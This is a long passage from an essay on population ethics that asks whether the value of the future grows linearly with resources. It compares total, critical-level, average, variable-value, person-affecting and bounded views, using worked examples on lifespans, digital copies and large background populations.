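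Arrhenius has suggested accommodating the preference for longer lives with a view he calls soft comparativism. It values an outcome by its total welfare minus a penalty for comparative harm, the amount by which people are worse off than they could have been. Suppose that an existing person can have either 140 good years or 70, and that in the second case a new person gets the other 70. Total welfare is the same in both cases, but in the second the existing person is 70 years worse off than they could have been. With the penalty at full weight, replacement is therefore worth 70, while extension is worth the full 140 because the new person suffers no comparative harm if they never exist.

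Lewis objects that this penalty can become too large. In one of his examples, Ann can live alone with a welfare of 10, or she can have 11 and share the world with three new people, one with 10 and two with 1 each. The larger world has three versions, and a different newcomer has the 10 in each. Every version has a total welfare of 23, but two of the newcomers could each have been 9 better off, so the penalty is 18 and the value is 5. Ann's solitary world has a penalty of only 1, because she could have had 11, so its value is 9. On this view, the solitary world is therefore better, even though it has less than half the total welfare and Ann herself is worse off in it.

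Lewis's own argument favours replacement. He starts from prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people whose lives contain less welfare, and applies it to people who don't yet exist. If the value of a life is the square root of its lifetime welfare, and each year adds 1 unit of welfare, a single 700-year life is worth about 26, while ten 70-year lives are together worth about 84.

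Lewis supports this with a thought experiment. Ten possible people must choose between the two arrangements without knowing which of them they will be. Under life extension, each has a one-in-ten chance of living for 700 years and otherwise never exists. Lewis thinks they would all choose the other arrangement, which guarantees each of them 70 years.

The argument treats never existing as a kind of loss. If a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old are caught in a fire and each would live another ten years if rescued, it is natural to rescue the 20-year-old first, because they have had less life so far. But someone who is never conceived doesn't exist to be rescued. Lewis defends the idea that non-existence is worse for a person than a good life, and notes that the prioritarian version of his argument doesn't depend on it. Another problem with the lottery is that people may choose the safe option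 simply because they dislike risk, which need not reflect how well a life goes. Maskin makes the same point about consumption.

Lewis treats childhood as an investment. The early years use many resources and prepare people for the larger goods of adult life, so a very short life wastes the investment. He therefore avoids the conclusion that it is best to spread years among vast numbers of people who each live for a microsecond. Lifetime welfare at first grows faster than lifespan and later, he thinks, more slowly. His own choices between gambles suggest an ideal lifespan of 50 to 60 years. He would take a one-in-three chance of living to 60 over a certain 20 years, but he prefers a certain 60 years to a three-in-four chance of 80.

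He admits that without diminishing returns the ideal lifespan could be far longer, or even unlimited, and he has since come to tentatively support life extension. His figures record one person's reactions to imaginary gambles, so they deserve very little weight. But the structure of his argument is useful because it shows that the best lifespan depends on how much it takes to start a life as well as on how quickly the returns to extending it diminish.

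### The cost of starting a life

Suppose that raising a new adult takes as many resources as supporting one for 20 years, that childhood itself adds nothing to welfare, and that an adult life of T years has welfare proportional to T^α. If resources are the only limit on the number of people, the best length for an adult life is 20 × α/(1 − α) years. This length balances the resources needed to start another life against the diminishing returns of continuing the present one.

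| α | Best length of adult life |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 80 years |
| 0.9 | 180 years |
| 0.99 | 1,980 years |
| 1 | no limit |

A small change in α makes an enormous difference, and no one has measured α. But if the population size can vary, total welfare is proportional to resources whatever the value of α, because extra resources can support more lives of the best length. Diminishing returns to long life prevent welfare from being proportional to resources only when the number of people is fixed.

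Diminishing returns within a life also mean that a few very long lives produce less total welfare than many shorter ones using the same resources. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn in *No Easy Eutopia* that, on the total view, a small population of extremely long-lived people could lose most of the value it could have achieved. The loss depends on α. If start-up costs are negligible, one life of 80,000 years has 50% of the welfare of a thousand 80-year lives when α is 0.9, and 3% when α is 0.5.

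Very short lives can be a poor use of resources even if each year is equally good. Boucekkine, Fabbri and Gozzi (2014), in *Egalitarianism under population change*, study an economy in which people are the only productive resource. Each person produces an amount a every year for a fixed lifespan T, and each birth uses an amount b of resources. Society chooses how many children to have to maximise total welfare, discounting the future somewhat. People always have positive welfare in this model, so no life is bad in itself.

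Yet if lifespans are short enough, the best plan is to have no children at all. The people already alive consume everything they produce, and the population dies out. Children are the model's only way to transfer resources to the future, and people who die young repay too little of what it cost to raise them. The threshold is

T0 = −(1/ρ) × ln(1 − ρ(1 − σ)b/a)

where ρ is the discount rate and σ measures how fast the returns to consumption diminish. Suppose that a birth costs 20 years of one person's output, the discount rate is 2% and σ is 0.5. The threshold is then about 11 years. Between 11 and 20 years, people still don't produce enough to cover the cost of raising them, but the children's own welfare justifies some births, and the population dies out gradually.

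Boucekkine and colleagues assume that everyone starts work at birth and that raising children is the only way to save, so the threshold is not an estimate for real societies. The result also depends on births being expensive. If making a copy of a digital mind costs what the copy produces in an hour, the threshold under the same formula is about half an hour. The cost of raising children gives a society good reason to want long human lives, but the cost of copying would do very little to prevent the brief digital lives that Shulman and Bostrom describe.

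## Which population views make the total grow with resources

More people, more copies and longer lives can each make total welfare grow with resources. Whether this growth makes the world better depends on the population view, which is the rule for ranking outcomes that differ in how many individuals exist and how well off they are. The greatest value achievable with a stock of resources R also depends on the view.

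To compare the views, suppose again that N people share resources R equally and that each person's welfare follows the logarithmic curve, with a zero level of $1,000. Unless stated otherwise, everyone lives for the same number of years, so yearly welfare can represent lifetime welfare.

### The total view

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, N × u(c). This sum is largest when everyone is at c* = $2,718, where it equals R/(e c0), as derived earlier.

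The main reason for the view is that a good life seems good however many other lives there are. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that this gives a very simple explanation of why human extinction would be so bad. Most of the loss would be the good lives that never began.

The main objection to the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. In Parfit's original statement, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better (quoted in Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*).

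Parfit's comparison leaves out the resources each population uses. A thousand people who consume $16,000 each have a total welfare of 2,773. Someone who consumes $1,010 has a welfare of about 0.01, so it would take about 279,000 such people to reach the same total, and they would use almost 18 times the resources. With a fixed stock of resources, supporting lives that close to the zero level is wasteful, and on the total view each person should consume c* instead.

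But c* is low enough to raise a similar worry. On the total view, it would be better to replace the thousand people at $16,000 with 5,886 people at $2,718, though each person's welfare would be 1 instead of 2.77. On the baseline curve of Adhami and colleagues, c* is only about $790 a year. To maximise total welfare, a rich society would have to give up most of its comforts to make room for more people, and many would find that as hard to accept as Parfit's example.

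Parfit also showed how hard the conclusion is to avoid. If 1,000 people have a welfare of 10, adding 1,000 others with a welfare of 6, without affecting anyone else, doesn't seem to make things worse. Giving everyone 8.5 instead then looks like an improvement, because it raises the total from 16,000 to 17,000 and removes the inequality. The population has doubled and everyone is worse off than the original 1,000 were, yet neither step seems to make things worse. After 28 rounds of doubling the population by adding people at 60% of the current welfare and then giving everyone 85% of it, welfare is down to about 0.1. Anyone who rejects this result has to reject one of the steps, or deny that "at least as good as" carries over from one comparison to the next.

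Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion (*In Defence of Repugnance*, 2008). He argues that four separate arguments support it, while the opposition relies only on an intuition that several factors may distort. For example, nobody can picture billions of people, so adding more of them may make little difference to how good the outcome seems.

The 2021 statement by Zuber and 28 other scholars makes the weaker claim that a theory doesn't have to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be minimally adequate. Spears (2021), who signed it, says that some signatories think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but wouldn't mind if it were, and some think it makes no sense. The signatories include Ng, Asheim and Zuber, who have all developed theories that avoid it. Commenters on Spears's summary objected that the statement contains little argument and relies on the standing of its signatories. That is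 a fair criticism of the statement as a defence of the total view, but the statement is still good evidence that experts no longer treat the Repugnant Conclusion as an automatic refutation.

Mogensen describes a version of the total view that avoids the conclusion. It gives each life two scores, one for higher goods such as understanding and one for lower pleasures. The outcome with the larger sum of higher goods is better, and lower pleasures matter only when those sums are equal. No number of lives with only mild pleasures could therefore outweigh a population with higher goods.

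With this change, the greatest possible total is still proportional to resources. If a person who consumes c has h(c) of the higher goods, that total is R multiplied by the highest value of h(c)/c. But the standard of living that maximizes it could be much higher than before, because people may need a fair amount of comfort and education before they get any higher goods.

### Subtracting a critical level

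Critical-level views also add up lives, but they first subtract a fixed amount, α, from each person's welfare. The value of an outcome is

N × (u(c) − α)

so a new person makes the outcome better only if their welfare is above α. With logarithmic welfare, this has the same effect as raising the zero level from c0 to c0 e^α. The best consumption is c0 e^(1+α), and the greatest value is R/(c0 e^(1+α)).

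| Critical level α | Best consumption | Value per unit of resources, relative to the total view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,718 | 100% |
| 1 | $7,389 | 37% |
| 2 | $20,086 | 14% |
| 3 | $54,598 | 5% |

The greatest value is proportional to R in every row. A positive critical level also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because it makes lives barely worth living count against an outcome. So someone can reject that conclusion and still think value is linear in resources.

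The drawback is that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare, which Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls the Sadistic Conclusion. With α at 1, ten new people with a welfare of 0.5 change the value by −5, while one new person with a welfare of −3 changes it by −4. A worse version also follows, in which adding any population of miserable people, however large, is better than adding some population of people with good lives.

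Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, consider a broad class of views that includes the total, average and critical-level views. They prove that any view in this class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion, provided that a fixed group of people matters less and less to the comparison as more people at a single welfare level join them.

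The blog post *Embracing the "sadistic" conclusion* replies that the conclusion is "practically void of content" and easy to accept. This is partly right. In the example above, adding the miserable life isn't an improvement on a critical-level view, and adding nobody would be better than either option, so the word "sadistic" is misleading. But the view still implies that adding ten lives that are good for the people living them makes the world worse, which is harder to explain.

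Another objection concerns the sharp boundary at the critical level, α. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley imagines making a life worse by one hangnail's worth of pain at a time. At some step the life drops from just above the critical level to or below it. A single life without that last hangnail is then better than any number of lives with it.

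Some views replace the single critical level with a range. On these views, one outcome is at least as good as another only if it has at least as much value at every critical level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 2, no single population size is best for a given stock of resources. Any standard of living between $2,718 and $20,086 is acceptable, in the sense that no other way of dividing the resources is better.

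### Critical levels and short lives

When lifespans differ, a critical level applies to the whole life. Suppose the welfare of a life has to exceed A and each life lasts T years. The value of an outcome works out as

R × (u(c) − A/T)/c

so the critical level per year is A/T. A lifetime level of 80 amounts to 1 a year for someone who lives for 80 years, and to 0.1 for someone who lives for 800. Longer lives therefore bring the value per unit of resources closer to that of the total view. Some philosophers regard this as a merit, because it explains why one long life seems better than two short ones with the same total welfare.

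A digital copy that lasts a single day would need welfare at a rate of 29,200 a year to reach the same lifetime level. If a computer runs 365 such copies in a year, each as happy per hour as a person at c*, it contributes 1 on the total view and −29,199 on the critical-level view. On the critical-level view, doubling the number of computers doubles the loss.

Mogensen applies this to Hanson's forecast of an economy of emulated human minds. Hanson expects spurs, which are copies that exist for only minutes or hours, to do most of the work. Mogensen concludes that this future would be a moral catastrophe under a positive critical level, even if it looks very good on the total view.

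A defender could use a lower critical level for lives that are less unified over time, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson have proposed for animals. But Mogensen points out that this brings back the Repugnant Conclusion. If the level for ants is zero, enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any number of flourishing humans. A zero level for spurs would have the same consequence.

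### Giving numbers less weight

On the total view, twice as many people at the same welfare are twice as good. A number-weighted view makes them less than twice as good by replacing N with a power of N:

N^a × u(c)

where u(c) is average welfare and a is between 0 and 1. This a is a moral weight and has nothing to do with how quickly a population actually grows. The best consumption is c0 e^(1/a), and the greatest value is

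R^a / (a e c0^a)

The size of the best population is still proportional to resources, but its value is not. If a is 0.8, doubling resources multiplies that value by 1.74, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by about 63,000.

Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, look for a lower limit on a. They assume that adding a very well-off person, such as a professor in a rich country today, doesn't make the world worse. But if future people are much better off than the professor, an extra professor lowers the average across all of history. When the population is large and its average welfare is g times the professor's, the gain in numbers makes up for this only if a is at least 1 − 1/g.

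If the average is three times the professor's welfare, a must be at least 0.67, and if it is five times, at least 0.80. By the same formula, an average ten times as high requires at least 0.90, which makes value nearly linear in resources. So the more optimistic people are about the future, the harder it is for them to give population size little weight, unless they accept that adding a very good life can make the world worse.

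A number-weighted view does little to avoid repugnant comparisons. On the total view, a million people with a welfare of 0.1 match a thousand people with a welfare of 100. Spears and Stefánsson calculate that the number needed rises to about 5.6 million when a is 0.80, and about 32 million when a is 0.67. As Bossert and colleagues note, this kind of view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if the weight on numbers has an upper limit, but N^a grows without limit.

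### Variable-value views

The name "variable-value", coined by Thomas Hurka, usually refers to views that limit how much a larger population can add to an outcome's value at a given average welfare. On these views, the value is average welfare times f(N), where f rises with the population size N but never exceeds a fixed maximum. In Ng's version, the first person adds 1 to f(N), the second adds k, the third adds k², and so on, with k between 0 and 1, so f(N) never exceeds 1/(1 − k).

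This view is close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones, so extra people alone can add only a bounded amount of value. Suppose k is 0.9, so that the limit is 10, and resources are 10,000 times the zero level. The best population is then 27 people, with a value of about 56. If resources increase a millionfold, the best population rises only to 42. The value rises to about 191, mostly because each person is richer. If k were much closer to 1, value would grow almost in proportion to resources until the population was very large.

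Variable-value views are attractive because they let extra people matter a lot when the population is small, without letting numbers outweigh everything else. But they imply the Sadistic Conclusion. In Arrhenius's example, k is 0.9 and the population starts with one person, who has a welfare of 100. Adding two people with a welfare of 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person with a welfare of −1 gives about 94.

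Ng replied that a k close to 1 limits such results to less compelling cases, where the new people are much worse off than the others or the population is already very large. Arrhenius answered that the view then behaves more like the total view and has similar implications. Suppose, for example, that adding one person with a welfare of 1 to 10 trillion people with an average welfare of 100 wouldn't make things worse. Spears and Stefánsson's general argument then implies that 10 trillion people with a welfare of 1 must be better than 10 billion people with a welfare of 90.

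Theodore Sider examined a version in which good lives never count against an outcome. It ranks people by welfare and gives full weight to the happiest, k to the next, k² to the one after that, and so on, with a separate ranking for bad lives. Sider rejected the view because it favours inequality. With k at 0.9, an outcome where two people have welfare of 11 and 8.95 is better than one where both have 10, although its total is lower.

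### The average view

On the average view, only average welfare matters. If N people share resources R equally, the value is ln(R/(N c0)), which is greatest when one person has everything. Doubling the resources adds 0.69 for any fixed number of people, including one. New people raise the value only if they are better off than the existing average.

MacAskill has pointed out an exception. If even one possible individual's welfare is linear in resources, average welfare is approximately linear too. Someone who could live as long as their resources lasted would have such welfare. Giving that person all the resources would raise the average by the total view's R/(e c0) divided by the number of people who ever live. The slope would be tiny, but the best future would still improve in proportion to its resources.

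The average view appeals to people who care about how well lives go rather than how many there are, and it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But it implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding a larger number of people with positive welfare. If 100 people each have a welfare of 50, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 49.4, while adding ten people at 40 lowers it to 49.1.

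A defender of the average view can reply, as before, that adding nobody is better than either. That reply fails in another of Parfit's examples, which Arrhenius cites. In it, most people live in agony, and their children would suffer slightly less than they do. The average view implies that having these children is better than having none, because it raises the average. I can think of no good answer to this, and few philosophers defend the view.

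### Person-affecting views

The person-affecting approach holds that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Many of its supporters also hold that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. If both claims are right, creating a happy person doesn't benefit that person, so their happiness is not in itself a reason to create them.

Person-affecting views differ over whose welfare counts in the ordinary way. Thornley (2024), in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, calls everyone else "extra". For presentists, future people are extra. For necessitarians, people are extra if their existence depends on the choice being made. "Hard" versions forbid creating happy people if doing so leaves those who aren't extra any worse off, while "soft" versions can permit it but never require it.

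If only the welfare of M existing people counts, resources R are worth M × ln(R/(M c0)). Each doubling of R adds 0.69 per person, and creating more happy people adds nothing. But if existing people could buy extra years at a constant price, and each year were as good as the last, their maximum total welfare would be R/(e c0), the same as on the total view. The two views would then disagree only about who should receive the resources.

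Person-affecting views are appealing partly because they don't require existing people to become poor so that others can exist. Thornley imagines a future with 10^17 wonderful lives that depend on humanity's survival, compared with the eight billion people alive now. On the total view, it would be worth reducing everyone's life today from wonderful to barely worth living to raise the chance of that future by about one in 12 million. This sacrifice would be wrong on hard person-affecting views and not required on soft ones.

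When someone is copied, it may be unclear whether the copy is an extra person. In Thornley's example, surgeons could divide the brain of a woman called Anna between two identical bodies. Her life would have a welfare of 80 without the operation. If they operate, her life before the operation has a welfare of 70, and the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, have 100 each.

If Lefty and Righty are both extra, hard views forbid the operation, since Anna's own welfare falls from 80 to 70. Yet both continue her memories and consciousness. If only Lefty survived, the operation would seem very good for Anna, and it's hard to see how Righty's survival could make it bad. Treating only one as extra would be arbitrary, because they are alike in every relevant way.

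If instead neither is extra, Thornley argues that the problems of the total view return in a new form. Dividing each person into many successors whose lives are barely worth living could be better than leaving everyone undivided with a wonderful life. On the logarithmic curve, a society that could divide its members freely would aim for R/(e c0) successors at c*, as the total view recommends.

Two running copies of a digital mind raise the same problem if both start from the original's state. If both copies count as continuations of the original, the value of copying is linear in resources. Thornley also considers giving each successor half weight, but argues that this can still rule out divisions that would be better for the original person.

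### The argument against neutrality

Person-affecting views usually imply that adding a happy person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. In the 2025 symposium, Mogensen argued that this can't be right. The version of his argument below uses different welfare numbers, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| Outcome | Ada | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −3 | – | – |
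| B | 10 | – | 3 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 3 | – |
| D | 10 | −3 | 10 | – |

B seems clearly better than A, because it has two happy people in place of a miserable one. B and C each contain one person at 10 and two at 3, so they seem equally good. C and D contain the same three people, and D's total is higher (17 instead of 16), so anyone who ranks outcomes with the same people by their total will consider D better. D is then also better than B, so if B is better than A, D is too.

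But D is A with one extra happy person. If adding happy people is neutral, D can't be better than A, and so B can't be better than A either. Mogensen finds it absurd to deny that B is better than A, and concludes that neutrality is false.

One response is to deny that B and C are equally good, on the grounds that it matters who exists. The drawback is that the ranking then depends on people's identities even when the two populations look exactly alike. Another response is that an outcome's value depends on which other options are available. Mogensen replies that outcomes can happen without anyone choosing them, and that it would be odd if an extra happy person made the world better only when nobody had brought it about.

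He has more sympathy for a weaker claim, that neutrality is only about obligations. Perhaps nobody has a duty to create happy people, even though the world is better with them in it. This seems to me the most promising way to keep the intuition. The value of the best outcome could then be linear in resources even if nobody is obliged to bring it about.

Neutrality also implies that a population with an extra happy person is incomparable with the same population without them, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, adding someone with a welfare of 5 and adding the same person with a welfare of 6 would both be as good as adding nobody, and therefore as good as each other, even though the second is better.

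Now suppose that new resources raise an existing person's welfare from 5 to 6 and also support a new person with 1. Mogensen, building on an argument by John Broome, compares this with an outcome in which both have 5. That outcome is better than 6 and 1, because it is more equal and has a higher total. But if adding a happy person is neutral, it isn't better than the original person living alone with 5. So the outcome with 6 and 1 can't be better than the original either, even though the existing person gains and the new person has a good life. Broome calls neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out other good and bad changes in this way.

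### Views that count only bad lives

Most people who think that creating happy people is neutral also think that creating miserable people is bad. This combination is called the procreation asymmetry. It matches the common intuition that a couple does nothing wrong by not having a happy child, but has a strong reason not to have a child whose life would be full of suffering.

On a simple asymmetric view, each new good life counts for zero and each new bad life counts in full, so population growth can make things worse but never better. Suppose that 99% of new people have a welfare of 1 and the other 1% have −1. Each new person adds 0.98 on average on the total view, but subtracts 0.01 on the asymmetric view. If the population grows with resources, value on the asymmetric view is still linear, but it falls as resources rise. The best use of extra resources would then be to create nobody and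 spend everything on people who already exist.

Critics such as Nils Holtug object that the asymmetry would therefore favour human extinction, because any large future population will include some miserable people. Mogensen thinks this objection is hasty because it relies on the assumption that a bad change and a neutral change must add up to a bad one. The argument about greedy neutrality gives people who accept neutrality good reason to reject that assumption.

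In his example, one person has a welfare of 5. Adding two people, each with a welfare of 1, is neutral. Changing the new people's welfare to −1 and 5 is plausibly an improvement, because one gains twice what the other loses. The final outcome is therefore not worse than the original, even though one of the new lives is bad. This kind of asymmetric view allows good lives to offset bad ones, but it still gives no positive value to a larger happy population.

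Negative utilitarianism goes further and counts only suffering, including the suffering in lives that are good overall. The highest possible value is zero, which an empty world would also reach. Extra resources help only while they can prevent suffering.

### How the views treat each route

The table is based on two assumptions: new people and copies live at the standard that is best on the view in question, and each extra year of life for an existing mind takes the same amount of resources and is as good as the last. Life extension then gives linear value on almost every view, because nearly all of them count the lifetime welfare of people who exist anyway. The views differ far more on new people and copies.

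| View | More people | More copies | Longer or faster lives for existing minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Linear | Linear | Linear |
| Critical-level, with α above 0 | Linear, but with a smaller slope | Linear for long-lived copies, and negative for very short-lived ones | Linear |
| Number-weighted, N^a | Grows as R^a | Grows as R^a | Linear |
| Variable-value | A bounded gain from numbers | A bounded gain from numbers | Linear |
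| Average | No gain from numbers | No gain from numbers | Linear, with a very small slope |
| Person-affecting | Nothing | Nothing if copies are new people, and linear if they continue the original | Linear |
| Simple asymmetric | Nothing, or a loss if some lives are bad | The same, if copies are new people | Linear |
| Negative utilitarian | Nothing, or a loss if there is any suffering | Nothing, or a loss if there is any suffering | Nothing, or a loss if there is any suffering |

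## Views on which value levels off

Someone can accept that total welfare could grow in proportion to resources but deny that the value of the outcome would too. On a bounded view, extra good lives may always make an outcome better, but they can never raise its value above some ceiling.

### A good society around one star

The idea that value has a ceiling is attractive because a society can seem close to ideal while using very few of the resources within reach. MacAskill's example is common-sense eutopia, a large and very happy society whose members can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Wars have ended and nature on Earth has recovered. But they never leave the solar system, and their society ends when the Sun dies, billions of years from now.

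Humanity could eventually reach about 10^22 stars. If value is linear in resources, common-sense eutopia has only about 1/10^22 of the value of an ideal civilisation that uses all those stars. That fraction is far too small by MacAskill's own common-sense intuitions.

*No Easy Eutopia* defines such fractions using gambles. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction. The linear view implies that a 0.001% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is about 10^17 times as good as a guarantee of common-sense eutopia.

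A defender of the linear view can reply that people shouldn't always take the better gamble, because it may be wrong to risk everyone's life, however large the prize. This weakens the objection somewhat, but ranking the gamble as better still looks odd, even when no tiny probabilities are involved. On the linear view, a 10% chance of a common-sense eutopia 20 times the size, with a 90% chance of extinction, is better than a certainty of the ordinary-sized one.

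If value has a low ceiling, both conclusions reverse. Let x be the amount of good in a future, measured so that common-sense eutopia has x = 1, and let value be x/(x + 1), which has a ceiling of 1. Common-sense eutopia then has a value of 0.5. A society 20 times as large has a value of 0.95, so a 10% chance of it has an expected value of 0.095, well below that of a guaranteed common-sense eutopia.

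A more technical reason for a ceiling is also that the usual axioms for choosing between gambles fail if they have to cover gambles with infinite expected value. If value has no limit, a gamble with infinitely many possible prizes can have infinite expected value even though every prize is finite.

### A ceiling on the value of the universe

A bounded view has to specify what the ceiling applies to. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural answer is the universe as a whole, including any distant civilisations. They point out that this version is linear in practice. The universe is probably so large that humanity can add only a small amount to its total, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a small interval.

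For example, suppose that 1,000 other civilisations have each produced as much welfare as humanity could with all the resources it can reach. Call that amount one unit, let T be the total welfare in the universe, and let value be T/(T + 1,000). Humanity adds 0.000250 to this value if it uses all its resources and 0.000125 if it uses half. Half the resources therefore give 50.01% of the achievable gain, even though value can never reach 1.

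If humanity were alone and the curve were T/(T + 0.01), half the resources would give 99% of the gain. So the practical effect of the ceiling depends on how much life exists elsewhere, which nobody knows. If the universe were infinite and already contained infinitely many good lives, its value would be at the ceiling and humanity could add nothing.

### A ceiling on what humanity adds

If the ceiling applies only to the difference that humanity makes, value levels off regardless of what exists elsewhere. But such a view can prefer an option that gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 10 units of welfare. One option adds 5 units in either case, so the total will be 5 or 15. Another adds 16 units if the rest contains 0 and removes 4 if it contains 10, so the total will be 16 or 6. The second option offers better prospects, since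 its higher total is 16 rather than 15 and its lower total is 6 rather than 5. A view with a low ceiling on humanity's contribution can still prefer the first, because it counts adding 16 units as little better than adding 5.

A view on which value levels off also needs a rule for combining good and bad. Let g be the amount of good in a future and b the amount of bad, and let v be a curve that levels off for large amounts of good. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good before applying the curve, which gives v(g − b). Separate aggregation applies the curve to the good and the bad separately and adds the results, which gives v(g) + v(−b).

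The two rules can give very different results. The table below is for a civilisation around 10^22 stars, with v(x) = x/(x + 1) for good things. The unit is again one common-sense eutopia, or one star system's worth. The third column uses the mirror image of this curve for bad things, and the last column counts bad things without limit.

| Amount of bad | Joint | Separate, with a floor | Separate, no floor |
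|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 star systems | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1 star system | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 star systems | 1 | 0.09 | −9 |
| 10^21 star systems | 1 | 0 | −10^21 |

On separate aggregation, one star system removes at least half of the achievable value, even though it is only one part in 10^22 of this civilisation. The same share of today's global wealth of about $400 trillion would be four millionths of a cent. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that these views are as hard to satisfy as linear ones.

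However, they are hard to satisfy in a different way, because a civilisation needs to remove even the last traces of suffering, and more resources may make this harder. The greatest achievable value still levels off as resources grow, and a civilisation with ten star systems and nothing bad in it is already 91% of the way to the ceiling. But if 1% of everything is always bad, value on the version with a floor rises from 0.49 with one star system to 0.82 with ten, then falls to 0.49 with a hundred and 0.09 with a thousand.

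Joint aggregation avoids this extreme sensitivity, but it has a problem that *No Easy Eutopia* calls scale tipping. A million galaxies of flourishing and a million galaxies of equally intense suffering cancel out, making the outcome only as good as extinction. Adding a single common-sense eutopia around one star would raise the value to 0.5, which seems implausibly large for such a small change.

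It is also unclear how a bounded view should treat very bad outcomes. If value has a lower bound, an outcome close to it can hardly get worse, so a small benefit could justify a vast amount of extra suffering. If value has no lower bound, a small risk of a terrible future can outweigh any good one. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which common-sense eutopia has a value of 0.8 and the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000. With those figures, extinction would be better than a common-sense eutopia with a one-in-12,000 risk of the worst future.

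These objections are serious, but the linear view also has an implication that is hard to accept: a gamble that almost certainly ends in extinction can be better than common-sense eutopia. Someone unsure whether value has a ceiling therefore needs a way to weigh the views. One method is to set extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view, then average the values, weighted by confidence in each view. Suppose that common-sense eutopia is worth 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. With equal confidence in all three, its average value is 0.53, so it is better than a 50% chance of the best future but worse than a 54% chance.

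Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it makes the linear view's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the discovery would have cut the linear view's influence over ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it was, even though it was no evidence against that view. They suggest that the linear view should, if anything, have more influence when every option is better than extinction. The suggestion is tentative because there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value across moral theories.

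### When most lives are beyond our influence

If the value of the whole universe has a ceiling, value is still almost linear in what humanity adds, because humanity is a small part of a large whole. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove more generally that many non-additive views rank our options as an additive view would if the background population, meaning the lives that exist whatever we choose, is large enough. Additive views, such as the total and critical-level views, add up a contribution from each life that doesn't depend on anyone else.

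The average view is the simplest case. Suppose that the background contains Z people with an average welfare of c, and we add n people who each have a welfare of w. The overall average changes by

n(w − c)/(Z + n)

When Z is much larger than n, the denominator hardly changes as n grows, so the gain is almost proportional to n(w − c). Each added life counts by how far its welfare is above or below the background average, as in the critical-level view with c as the critical level.

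Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 1. We can either raise all ten to 2 or leave them at 1 and add new people at 1.5. The table shows the resulting average welfare for background populations of different sizes, each with an average welfare of 0.

| Background population | Raise the ten to 2 | Add 100 people at 1.5 | Add 1,000 people at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.144 | 0.751 |
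| 1,000,000 | 0.000020 | 0.000160 | 0.00151 |

With no background population, the average view favours helping the existing ten, however many people we could add. With a background of a million, adding 1,000 people raises the average 9.99 times as much as adding 100. Tarsney and Thomas give a formula for a background size that guarantees agreement with the critical-level view. In this example, five background people are enough for the average view to favour adding 100 people over helping the existing ten.

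Whether adding people makes the outcome better or worse depends on c, the background average. If c were 2, each newcomer with a welfare of 1.5 would count as −0.5, and the outcome would worsen in proportion to the number of newcomers.

Variable-value views converge on the same critical-level view, since they behave like the average view when the population is very large. How large the background has to be depends on the particular view, because a variable-value view can be almost the same as the total view up to any population size. Similar reasoning applies to the number-weighted view, N^a times average welfare, although the theorem for variable-value views doesn't cover it. With a large background, the value of an added life on this view is roughly proportional to its welfare minus (1 − a) times the background average.

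Rank-discounted views order everyone from worst off to best off and give each person less weight than the one before. If the weights level off above zero, the view converges on the total view, because almost everyone added to a huge population has a rank where the weight has stopped changing. This holds as long as no added life is worse than the worst life in the background population. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) state this condition precisely in a preprint.

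No plausible additive view matches a view whose weights shrink towards zero by a constant factor, such as Asheim and Zuber's. Such a view gives nearly all the weight to the worst off of the people we add. For example, with enough background people at 100, adding two people at 99 is better on such a view than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000.

### How large the background is

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assuming that 100 billion are alive at any time and one in ten dies each year. The same method gives at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over the last 500 million years. Both numbers are far larger than the present human population, and larger than the 10^17 people who would live if Earth supported ten billion at a time for another billion years.

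These background populations are much too small, however, to make the average view linear over cosmic amounts of resources. Bostrom estimates that a civilisation spread across the stars could support 10^52 digital lives. With a background of 10^20 lives, value on the average view is close to linear up to about 10^18 new people at a given welfare. It reaches half of the greatest possible gain at 10^20 new people, and nearly all of it long before 10^52. Value would stay close to linear for longer only if far more lives were out of reach. The whole universe seems to be at least 100 times larger than the part humanity can reach, so if civilisations like ours are common, at least 99% of them are probably in the background, but there may be no others at all.

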